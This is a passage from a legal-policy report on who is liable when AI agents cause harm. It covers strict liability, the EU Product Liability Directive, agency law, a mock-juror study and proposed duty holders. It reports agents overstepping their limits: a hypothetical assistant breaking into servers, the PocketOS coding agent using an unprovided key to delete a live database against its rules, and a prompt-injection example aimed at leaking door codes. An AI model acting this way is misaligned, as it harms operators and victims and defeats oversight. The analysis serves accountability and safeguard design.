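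The rule helps less when even a carefully built agent would make some of the same errors, because it is then unclear whether carelessness contributed to the particular error that caused the harm. English courts sometimes accept proof that a defendant materially increased the risk of harm, but they have mostly limited that exception to diseases such as the cancer caused by asbestos.

### Alice's assistant under strict liability

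IMDA's group also considered a rule that would make several parties liable without proof of fault. Victims could claim from any party on a list, such as the model developer, the integrator and the operator. Whoever paid could then recover a share from each of the others, based on how much control each had. Disputes over these shares could take years, so the law might name one party to pay victims first, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the harm.

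In Alice's case, the model developer and Company Y would have to pay even if both had tested thoroughly. Alice would probably pay nothing, because the group treated her as a user rather than an operator. The group did not name the tool provider in its examples of parties to list, so a legislature would have to decide whether to list a firm whose tool worked correctly. The cloud company and its customers would no longer have to prove who was careless.

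Some members objected that strict liability would have no clear limits. It traditionally applies to dangerous activities and defective products. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a landowner had to pay when water burst from his reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members found the escaping water a useful comparison for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, while others were reluctant to call agents dangerous. A reservoir can flood only the land around it, but a general-purpose agent may do harm in many places and many ways. Firms might stay out of the market rather than accept that risk.

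Under strict liability, a firm with better safeguards should have fewer accidents to pay for, which weakens another objection, that strict liability treats careful and careless firms alike. Members also replied that even careful firms release agents knowing they are unpredictable. The objection is stronger for users, who may supervise an agent less closely if someone else always pays.

The group discussed several compromises. A law could limit strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, or cap the damages. It could also limit how far along a chain of events liability extends, so that the cloud company could recover damages but its customers, one step further away, could not. Instead of strict liability, courts could presume certain facts in the victim's favour unless a firm disproved them.

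### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen strict liability for some losses caused by agents. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date.

The Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider factors such as foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to learn after sale. The maker remains responsible for defects in updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

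An integrator that sells an agent would normally be its manufacturer. The maker of a component is also liable if the component made the product defective. Components include digital services that a product needs in order to work, so a model developer could be liable for a defective model inside another firm's agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the manufacturer's liability.

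The Directive also helps claimants get evidence, most of which is held by firms. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

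A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

Under these rules, people can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, breach of privacy and discrimination do not count on their own. Companies cannot claim for their own losses.

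| Event | Likely to be covered? |
|---|---|
| A defective home agent leaves an oven on and burns down a kitchen | Yes |
| A defective assistant destroys someone's only copies of family photographs | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | No: the data is professional and the claimant is a company |
| An agent pays $2 million on forged invoices | No: the loss is financial |
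| Alice's assistant exposes files and their owners lose money to identity theft | Probably not: the loss is financial |

The Directive therefore helps least with the losses that office agents are most likely to cause. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault easier to prove in ordinary negligence claims, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

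Britain's product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably does not cover pure software. Whittaker says the Law Commission plans to review this. In the United States, no jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to a mock-juror study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). American courts can still apply general product law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, and the parties later settled.

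### Treating the agent like an employee

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) draws ideas from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, but does not apply it directly to software. Under American agency law, a principal must pay for an agent's wrong if the agent had authority to act or the principal approved the act afterwards. A principal must also pay for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent.

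By analogy, Alice would probably owe nothing under the rule on authority, because she did not authorise the break-in or approve it later. Company Y might still have to pay for choosing an unsuitable model or supervising it badly. American agency law limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Critics whom Kolt quotes warn that the comparison could let an operator avoid paying by giving its agent more freedom, because a principal's liability usually depends on control. OSHA faced a similar problem with Fama Construction, which it suspected of staying out of its roofers' work to avoid liability. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar who also belonged to IMDA's group, objects that agency law presumes the AI system itself has an underlying responsibility. The UK taskforce similarly concluded that nobody can be vicariously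 liable for an AI system, because it is not a person. An employer can still be liable when an employee misuses an AI system.

Non-delegable duties avoid this difficulty. A hospital must see that its patients receive careful treatment, whoever provides it. If an AI tool recommends a dangerous dose, the hospital is likely to be liable even if using the tool was reasonable, and it cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer. Most people harmed by a business's AI agent do not have the kind of relationship with its operator that a patient has with a hospital.

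Kolt suggests dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm beforehand and pay for it afterwards. A court would look at who had the safety test results, who could change the agent's design and who had money. This would often point to large developers. But Kolt warns against copying agency law's higher standard for specialists, because large companies might then avoid building specialised agents, such as those for medicine or law, and leave them to smaller firms that make less reliable ones.

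The few rulings so far suggest that courts can hold a company responsible for its AI without calling the AI an employee. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the court called the summaries Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users could check the sources. Both cases concerned what AI wrote, so a court would have to go further to treat an agent's break-in that nobody ordered as the company's own act.

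A software company can be its customers' legal agent. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which makes software for screening applications, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, applicants could sue the supplier as well as the employer that rejected them.

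When an agent makes a bad deal, its user may have to honour it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. The court held the exchange to the trades because the other side's programmer had not known of any mistake when writing its trading software. A dissenting judge would have asked whether every reasonable trader would have seen the price as an error. IMDA notes that the majority's approach fits agents poorly, since an agent may do something its programmer never considered.

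### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore applies to developers, integrators and operators.

AB 316 removes one defence but does not make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or claim that someone else was at fault. If Alice's victims sued in California, Company Y could not argue that the agent decided to break in by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a booking assistant breaking into a server. The two arguments rely on much the same facts, so the law's effect will depend on how courts separate them.

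AB 316 also does not specify how to divide a loss when agents from several companies work together. Suppose Alice's assistant passes the job to a booking agent, which passes the payment to a third company's agent, and Alice pays twice for the class. Srinivasan (2026) suggests three possible rules: each developer is liable for the whole loss, each is liable only for its own share of the fault, or courts presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Srinivasan also calls for a log of every handoff and a way to link each agent to its developer, because the log is of little use if nobody knows whose agent took each action.

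### Reaching the model developer

Other sources support Rossini's view that liability gaps are greatest for model developers. The UK taskforce expects general-purpose developers to be liable in fewer situations than firms that make narrow applications. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it.

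A victim who does sue the developer has to show what was wrong with its training or testing, which is the hardest part of an agent to examine. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, a court should let the claim go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Alice's case fits the proposal well, since a human assistant who broke into the servers would have committed a crime. The developer could still argue to the jury that it took reasonable care.

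Shavell noted that the threat of liability discourages developers from researching new risks. Making claims easier could also worsen this problem, which Ramakrishnan thinks no change to the liability rules can fully solve.

### Paying in full or by share

When several parties are liable, the liability rule determines how much the victim can collect from each. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them, which can then seek contributions from the rest. Under several liability, each party pays only for its own share of the fault.

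Suppose identity theft costs the cloud company's customers $1,000,000. A jury finds Company Y 60% at fault, the model developer 30% and Alice 10%. Company Y has $200,000, Alice has $20,000 and the developer can pay any amount.

| Rule | Company Y pays | Developer pays | Alice pays | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $200,000 | $300,000 | $20,000 | $480,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a party more than 50% at fault | $200,000 | $300,000 | $20,000 | $480,000 |
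| Joint and several liability for all | $200,000 | $780,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

Joint and several liability protects victims when a defendant cannot pay, but in this example it makes the developer pay for far more than its share of the fault. Many American states compromise by applying it only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold, often 50% or 51%. That compromise achieves nothing here, because the party above the threshold is the one that cannot pay.

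The EU Directive makes all liable firms pay jointly and severally. Colorado's new law on automated decisions instead divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. Under either approach, a developer does not have to pay if a court does not find it liable.

### How mock jurors move blame

American juries often decide these percentages, and they cannot assign a share to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested who receives that blame instead. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and each person judged two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deletes business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. The others involve a fake kidnapping, a leaked manuscript and a harmful diet plan.

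Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. Finally, participants learned some rules on compensation and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed how much each party might have to pay.

Of the 190 participants who passed attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants overall, including those outside this group, blamed it in 97 of the 389 usable answers. They blamed it more often in the deletion and manuscript cases, where the company behind the system had contributed to the harm.

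In the manuscript case, three participants first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reallocated the AI's share in different ways. The last column assumes a $100,000 loss and a rule that deducts the victim's share of the fault.

| What happened to the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User | Victim can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
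| The company took all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| The victim and user took more than all of it | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim, the user or both. This figure counts any blame that does not go to the company as "leakage", including the proportional change in the table's middle row. Once Nguyen and colleagues allowed for proportional changes, leakage remained in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is the better guide to whether people actively shift blame towards victims and users. Some of those 26 answers may still reflect second thoughts, because the study had no comparison group that answered the same question twice.

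The rules on compensation seldom changed the answers. Among participants who learned of a rule with an all-or-nothing threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among those who did not learn of one. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it might have to pay everything. The participant justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the case description mentioned no such promise.

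Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault just to make a company pay. But they did not tell participants which parties could afford to pay, so the experiment is a weak test of whether jurors would blame a rich company to help a victim. The participants also worked alone, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case.

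The proposal would protect a victim when blame moves from the AI to a user with no money. It would not help in the 23 answers where blame moved only to the victim, because the victim's share of the blame reduces the compensation no matter who pays it.

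## What would named duty holders for AI agents look like?

The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment divided the blame after the harm, without a list of what each firm should have done beforehand. A legislature could provide such a list by giving each firm behind an agent a role and a set of precautions, as Britain's CDM Regulations do for building projects. The operator would correspond to the client, the integrator to the principal designer, and the agent's supervisor to the principal contractor. These matches are inferred from what each party controls, because no published proposal seems to apply the CDM roles to AI agents. Treating the model developer as a supplier of work equipment has some official support.

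### Matching the roles

Suppose a property manager commissions an agent that reads tenants' repair requests, books tradespeople and pays them. The property manager is the operator. Like a construction client, it chooses the firms and sets the budget and the deadline. It also decides what the agent may use, such as the company's bank account and the door codes to the flats. It may know little about AI, just as most construction clients know little about scaffolding. Unlike a construction client, whose project ends when the building is complete, the operator may keep the agent running for years.

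The integrator resembles the principal designer because it can remove a danger before the agent starts work. For example, it could keep the door codes away from the agent and have tenants let the plumber in. It also has to make parts from several firms work together safely. But the integrator resembles a principal designer only when it builds for a particular customer. A firm that sells the same agent to 50,000 businesses cannot coordinate every installation, so it is more like a manufacturer of machinery. Whoever connects the product to the business's systems, often the operator's staff, then has to coordinate the installation.

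The principal contractor's counterpart is whoever supervises the agent while it runs, which could be the operator, the integrator or a specialist monitoring firm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) provides a test for choosing this party: someone accountable for an agent's action needs the authority to halt it, the relevant information, tools to change what happens and time to intervene.

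Time is the hardest of these to provide. A site manager who notices an uncovered hole can send for a cover, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work for agents that operate at such speed and scale. A supervisor therefore has to set most of the limits in advance. Suppose the repairs agent takes 600 actions an hour, too many for anyone to check properly. If only 1% of them, such as large payments, are hard to reverse, software can hold those for approval and the supervisor has one to consider every ten minutes.

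The supervisor also needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA product, launched in September 2026, that runs on separate hardware and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its restricted environment.

The model developer resembles a supplier under section 6 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires suppliers of work equipment to test it and warn customers about dangers. Baroness Buscombe, then a minister, said in a June 2018 government answer that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software" (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). Her answer does not bind the courts, and the Act's definition of equipment leaves room for doubt about software sold on its own. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how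 health and safety law applies to AI. A law for agents would have to extend the supplier's duties to lost data and money, which the Act does not cover.

Unlike most equipment, a model chooses how to do the job. In this respect it is more like a contractor's employee, except that it cannot owe duties. The developer's duty to test should therefore cover what the model does when it has tools and meets an obstacle, as well as the text it produces.

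Tool providers are suppliers too. For example, the payment service that the repairs agent uses can set spending limits or delay a transfer to a new account. End users resemble workers on a building site, who must take care and report dangers while the business holds the main duty.

Published proposals support the principle behind these matches. IMDA's group thought that responsibility should generally depend on each party's control, access to information and closeness to end users. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) recommends that rules for robots "assign responsibility where control resides". Liu notes that a cloud or model provider may control what a robot can do, while the effects on safety and jobs appear at the customer's site.

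### Draft duties and defaults

In the draft below, each party would have to do what is reasonably practicable. "Lead integrator" is the counterpart of the principal designer.

| Role | Safety duty | Information it must pass on | Who holds the duty by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Choose competent firms, allow enough time and money, and check that safeguards keep working | What the agent may use, whom it could harm and which actions are hard to reverse | Whoever puts the agent to work |
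| Lead integrator | Design out dangers, limit permissions and test the assembled agent | A safety file listing tools, permissions, test results and remaining risks | A business operator; for a private user, the firm that controls the design |
| Supervisor | Enforce limits, approve risky actions, stop the agent when necessary and keep logs | Accidents and near misses | A business operator; for a private user, the firm that runs the agent |
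| Model developer | Test how the model behaves as an agent and reduce the dangers | Known failures, suitable uses, planned changes and later warnings | Whoever supplies the model; the importer if the developer is abroad |
| Tool provider | Make dangerous commands safe through narrow keys, delays or confirmation | What each key permits, what a command can destroy and how to recover | Whoever supplies the tool |

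The operator would appoint the lead integrator and the supervisor in writing before the agent got access to live systems. One firm could hold both roles if it had the skills. A property manager that appointed nobody would hold both sets of duties itself, so it could not avoid the cost of supervision by leaving the role vacant. The suppliers' duties would apply without an appointment, and no contract could remove them.

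For private users, the draft borrows the default rule for homeowners in HSE's *Principal designers*, under which a role that nobody has been appointed to goes to the firm already in control. A company that sells and runs a personal assistant would therefore be the assistant's lead integrator and supervisor. In IMDA's hypothetical case, the company's terms made Alice responsible for whatever her assistant did. Under the draft, those terms would not relieve the company of its duty to make the assistant ask before it acted.

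The lead integrator would also need the power to keep the agent off live systems until it passed its tests. Without that power, the role could be as weak as that of Britain's planning supervisors.

These appointments would be excessive for an agent that drafts emails for a person to send. CDM requires them only when a project has more than one contractor. A law on agents could require them only for agents that can take hard-to-reverse actions in more than one firm's systems. Suppliers' duties would apply in every case.

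### Looking for missing duties

A list of roles can still omit a task. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for finding such gaps in safety-critical AI systems. A team of experts lists the people and organisations involved, what each must do and what information or equipment each relies on. The team draws these as a diagram and links every task to whoever is responsible. It then uses a set of prompts to check whether each task is missing, late, incomplete or wrongly done, whether two parties have duplicated it, and whether the person responsible has too much to do or the wrong skills.

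For the repairs agent, one task might be to check that a plumber's bank details are genuine. Nobody does the check if the integrator and the payment service each think the other does it. The check is late if the warning arrives after the money has gone. A clerk who has to check 400 plumbers a day has too much to do.

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and discarded the pedestrian's previous path each time, so it could not predict the collision properly. The car's automated braking system was off. The safety driver that night was distracted, and Uber did little to monitor whether its drivers were paying attention.

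The diagram connects Uber's weak risk assessment to the late warning, and the late warning to the driver's late reaction. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the civil case. Ryan and colleagues call an operator who absorbs blame for a system's behaviour a "liability sink", a term close in meaning to Elish's "moral crumple zone".

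Gaps are easier to find after an accident, when investigators have already explained what went wrong. Ryan and colleagues also used the method in advance, on a tool they are developing to predict complications of diabetes. Neither example tests whether it prevents harm, but the method is a practical way for a lead integrator to check the safety file.

### The PocketOS deletion under these duties

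Public accounts of the April 2026 deletion mention nobody with a coordinating role. Anysphere sold PocketOS a standard coding agent, Cursor, which PocketOS connected to its own code. Under the draft, PocketOS would therefore have been the operator and, by default, the lead integrator and supervisor. Anthropic, Anysphere and Railway would have had suppliers' duties.

| Precaution | Who would have had to act | What they could still dispute |
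|---|---|---|
| Limit credentials | PocketOS: keep powerful keys away from the agent. Railway: offer narrow keys and explain what each permits | Whether PocketOS should have known what its key could do |
| Separate backups | PocketOS: keep a recent copy elsewhere. Railway: explain where backups are and how it restores them | Whether PocketOS could rely on the backups Railway sold |
| Require approval | Anysphere: block destructive commands until a person approves. Railway: add a delay or confirmation | Whether Anysphere's safeguards should have caught a command sent directly to Railway |
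| Keep logs | PocketOS: keep them. Anysphere and Railway: make the records available | Whether the records are complete enough to explain the agent's choice |

The narrower tokens that Railway already offered might not have prevented the deletion. If the web domains PocketOS managed belonged to the live service, PocketOS would have needed a token for the live environment, and that token could presumably still have deleted the live database. Only Railway could have provided tokens limited to certain operations, but PocketOS could have stored its token where the agent would not find it.

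The written safeguards were also weaker than they looked. According to Crane, both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules should have stopped the agent. Under Ryan and colleagues' prompts, this would count as a duplicated task, but it gave little protection because both safeguards relied on the same model to follow instructions. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy live systems. Anysphere would have had to explain why these guardrails did not stop the command.

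Logs could settle a disagreement about how the agent got access to production code. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the deletion partly to a decision to give the agent that access. Crane says the agent gained access on its own. A record of which files the agent opened and which permissions PocketOS had given it would show whether someone had granted the access deliberately.

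Anthropic would have had to test whether its model used keys it came across and warn customers if it did. Outsiders would probably find it hardest to determine whether Anthropic had seen this behaviour before and could have trained it away without making the model much less useful.

The duties also would not determine how to divide any compensation. A firm that adds a safeguard after an accident has not necessarily admitted that it had a duty to add it earlier, although Tom's Hardware wrote that Railway's account appeared to admit some culpability.

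Railway's delay would have been enough here even if the other firms had made the same mistakes, so a supplier's duty would have helped more than a coordinator. A coordinator might still have noticed that all the written rules depended on one model and that PocketOS had no recent backup outside Railway. Those weaknesses would also matter in an accident that a delay could not undo.

### Putting most duties on developers

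Only the developer can retrain the model, and one improvement can reach every agent that runs on it. Suppose agents running on one model carry out 50 million tasks a month and cause serious damage in two out of every million. Halving that rate would prevent 50 accidents a month, far more than any single operator could prevent. There are also few leading developers, so a regulator could examine each of them closely. They can also afford extensive tests.

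California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI may show how much care American courts expect from developers. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

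But a developer cannot tell from a command alone whether it is a mistake. Deleting a storage volume is routine when an engineer is clearing out test data and disastrous when the volume holds a company's bookings. If developers had to prevent every bad outcome, they would have reason to make models refuse useful work or constantly ask for permission, and operators would have less reason to limit what their agents can reach.

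The argument for putting duties on developers is convincing for behaviour that is dangerous in almost any job, such as using a key that nobody gave the agent. It is much weaker for mistakes that depend on the customer's business.

### Putting most duties on operators

The operator decides to use the agent, chooses its task and permissions, and benefits from its work. Victims and regulators can usually identify the operator, even if they have never heard of the integrator.

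If operators could blame their software, they would have a reason to buy software they did not understand. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to use the system and act on its results.

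The main objection is that choosing an agent does not reveal its faults. Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor (2025), whose work Reed and colleagues discuss, argue that coherent accountability requires one party to have both knowledge and control. A property manager can decide whether an agent makes payments, but may not know that the agent's model tends to trust forged invoices.

Reed and colleagues would keep the operator primarily responsible and use regulation to place obligations on its suppliers too, for example through contracts. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, requires firms that outsource work to ensure that their suppliers disclose important problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A similar rule for agents could help small operators, which have little bargaining power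 individually, because a supplier that refused the required terms would lose every customer covered by the rule.

A second option is to regulate the supplier directly. The British Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated AI company would have to assess itself every year and take part in exercises that simulate serious incidents. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that foreign governments may object, and that regulators may lack the expertise to use the information they receive. The regime is designed to protect the financial system, so it would do little for a single business that loses its data.

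They would also replace some after-the-fact reviews with oversight while the agent runs. Reviewers would have access to live logs and possibly the power to suspend the agent, although much of this work would need other AI systems. As an interim standard, an agent would have to perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. This standard is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how quickly an agent can repeat an error. A clerk who misreads a new invoice format might make three wrong payments before a colleague notices, while an agent might make 3,000.

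Microsoft, which sells AI services, helped fund the research. The funding is relevant because the proposal leaves most responsibility with AI companies' customers, but it does not undermine the argument.

### Sharing duties under a coordinator

Under a shared scheme, each party takes the precautions within its control, and a named coordinator looks for anything the others have missed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) supports giving each party its own duties, describing responsibility as "not a pie". The operator's duty to limit permissions, for example, does not reduce the developer's duty to test its model. Compensation is different, because the more one firm pays of a $1 million loss, the less the others have to pay.

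The coordinator could start by asking each party what it thinks the agent can change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests comparing the answers of operators, reviewers, system owners and affected users, because inconsistent answers are evidence that they do not share an understanding of who is responsible. The technique comes from research on driving, not software. In the PocketOS case, this question might have revealed that Crane thought the token could change only web domains.

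Opponents can point to Britain's experience with CDM. Two versions of its design coordinator had too little influence over designers, and accident figures do not show that naming duty holders made building sites safer. A coordinator for AI agents could also produce long safety files that each of the other firms relied on someone else to read. A small integrator might also be unable to make a large model developer answer its questions.

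Some of these problems can be remedied. The coordinator could have the power to delay the agent's launch, suppliers could have a direct duty to answer safety questions, and a regulator could inspect a sample of agents. The arrangement would still cost money. It makes most sense for an agent like the property manager's, which handles other people's money and combines several firms' systems. For a standard office agent, better safeguards from its suppliers would probably achieve more.

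### Where agents differ from building projects

A principal designer knows which building it is working on, but a model developer may supply thousands of integrators, whose customers use the model in ways the developer never sees. The developer cannot join each project or read each safety file. It can publish known failures in a standard form and give integrators a way to report new ones, but integrators would have to pass the warnings on to operators.

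Unlike a rooflight, models and agents can also change after delivery. A developer can update a model overnight, and Reed and colleagues describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. Test results can therefore go out of date even if the operator has changed nothing. Developers could give notice of changes and keep the old version available while integrators test the new one, except when a security fix is urgent. The safety file would have to be kept up to date, like the golden thread for tall residential buildings.

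Open-weight models have no continuing supplier. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and the developer cannot withdraw those copies. The developer could still test the model before release and publish warnings afterwards. A firm that hosts the model or builds it into a product would have to take on the other continuing duties, as would an operator that downloads it directly, because it would be its own supplier. Meeting these duties could make even a free model expensive to use safely.

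Agents from firms with no client in common may also deal with each other. The property manager's agent might negotiate a price with a plumber's agent, and neither business could appoint a coordinator for both. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* leaves cases with several agents and several principals for separate work. In May 2026, Singapore's framework for agents added a discussion of risks from multi-agent systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

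Traffic law may be a better comparison here than construction law, because drivers follow common rules without belonging to the same project. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to an identified person or organisation, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes certifying agents that act in people's online accounts. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could refuse one that lacked revocable permission or auditable records. Neither proposal would stop an unregistered or uncertified agent from trying to gain access. Shapira and colleagues observed agents falling for false identities, so registrations would have to be hard to fake.

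Attackers cause some failures. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a repair request to make the agent send out the tenants' door codes. The firms would still have to take reasonable precautions, but sharing safety information becomes riskier because a detailed warning about how to trick a model also helps other attackers. A developer might therefore warn integrators privately and publish the details after the integrators have had time to protect their agents.

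Finally, a small operator may lack the skills to carry out its duties. A two-person letting agency may not know what an API token is, let alone how to restrict one. The law could treat such a business like a private user and give the coordinating duties to the firm that sells the agent. That firm would then be checking its own work, as a builder often does on a homeowner's project, so a regulator or independent tester would need to inspect some of its agents. Size alone would be a poor basis for the exemption. PocketOS was small, but it made software for a living and held data that other companies needed to operate.
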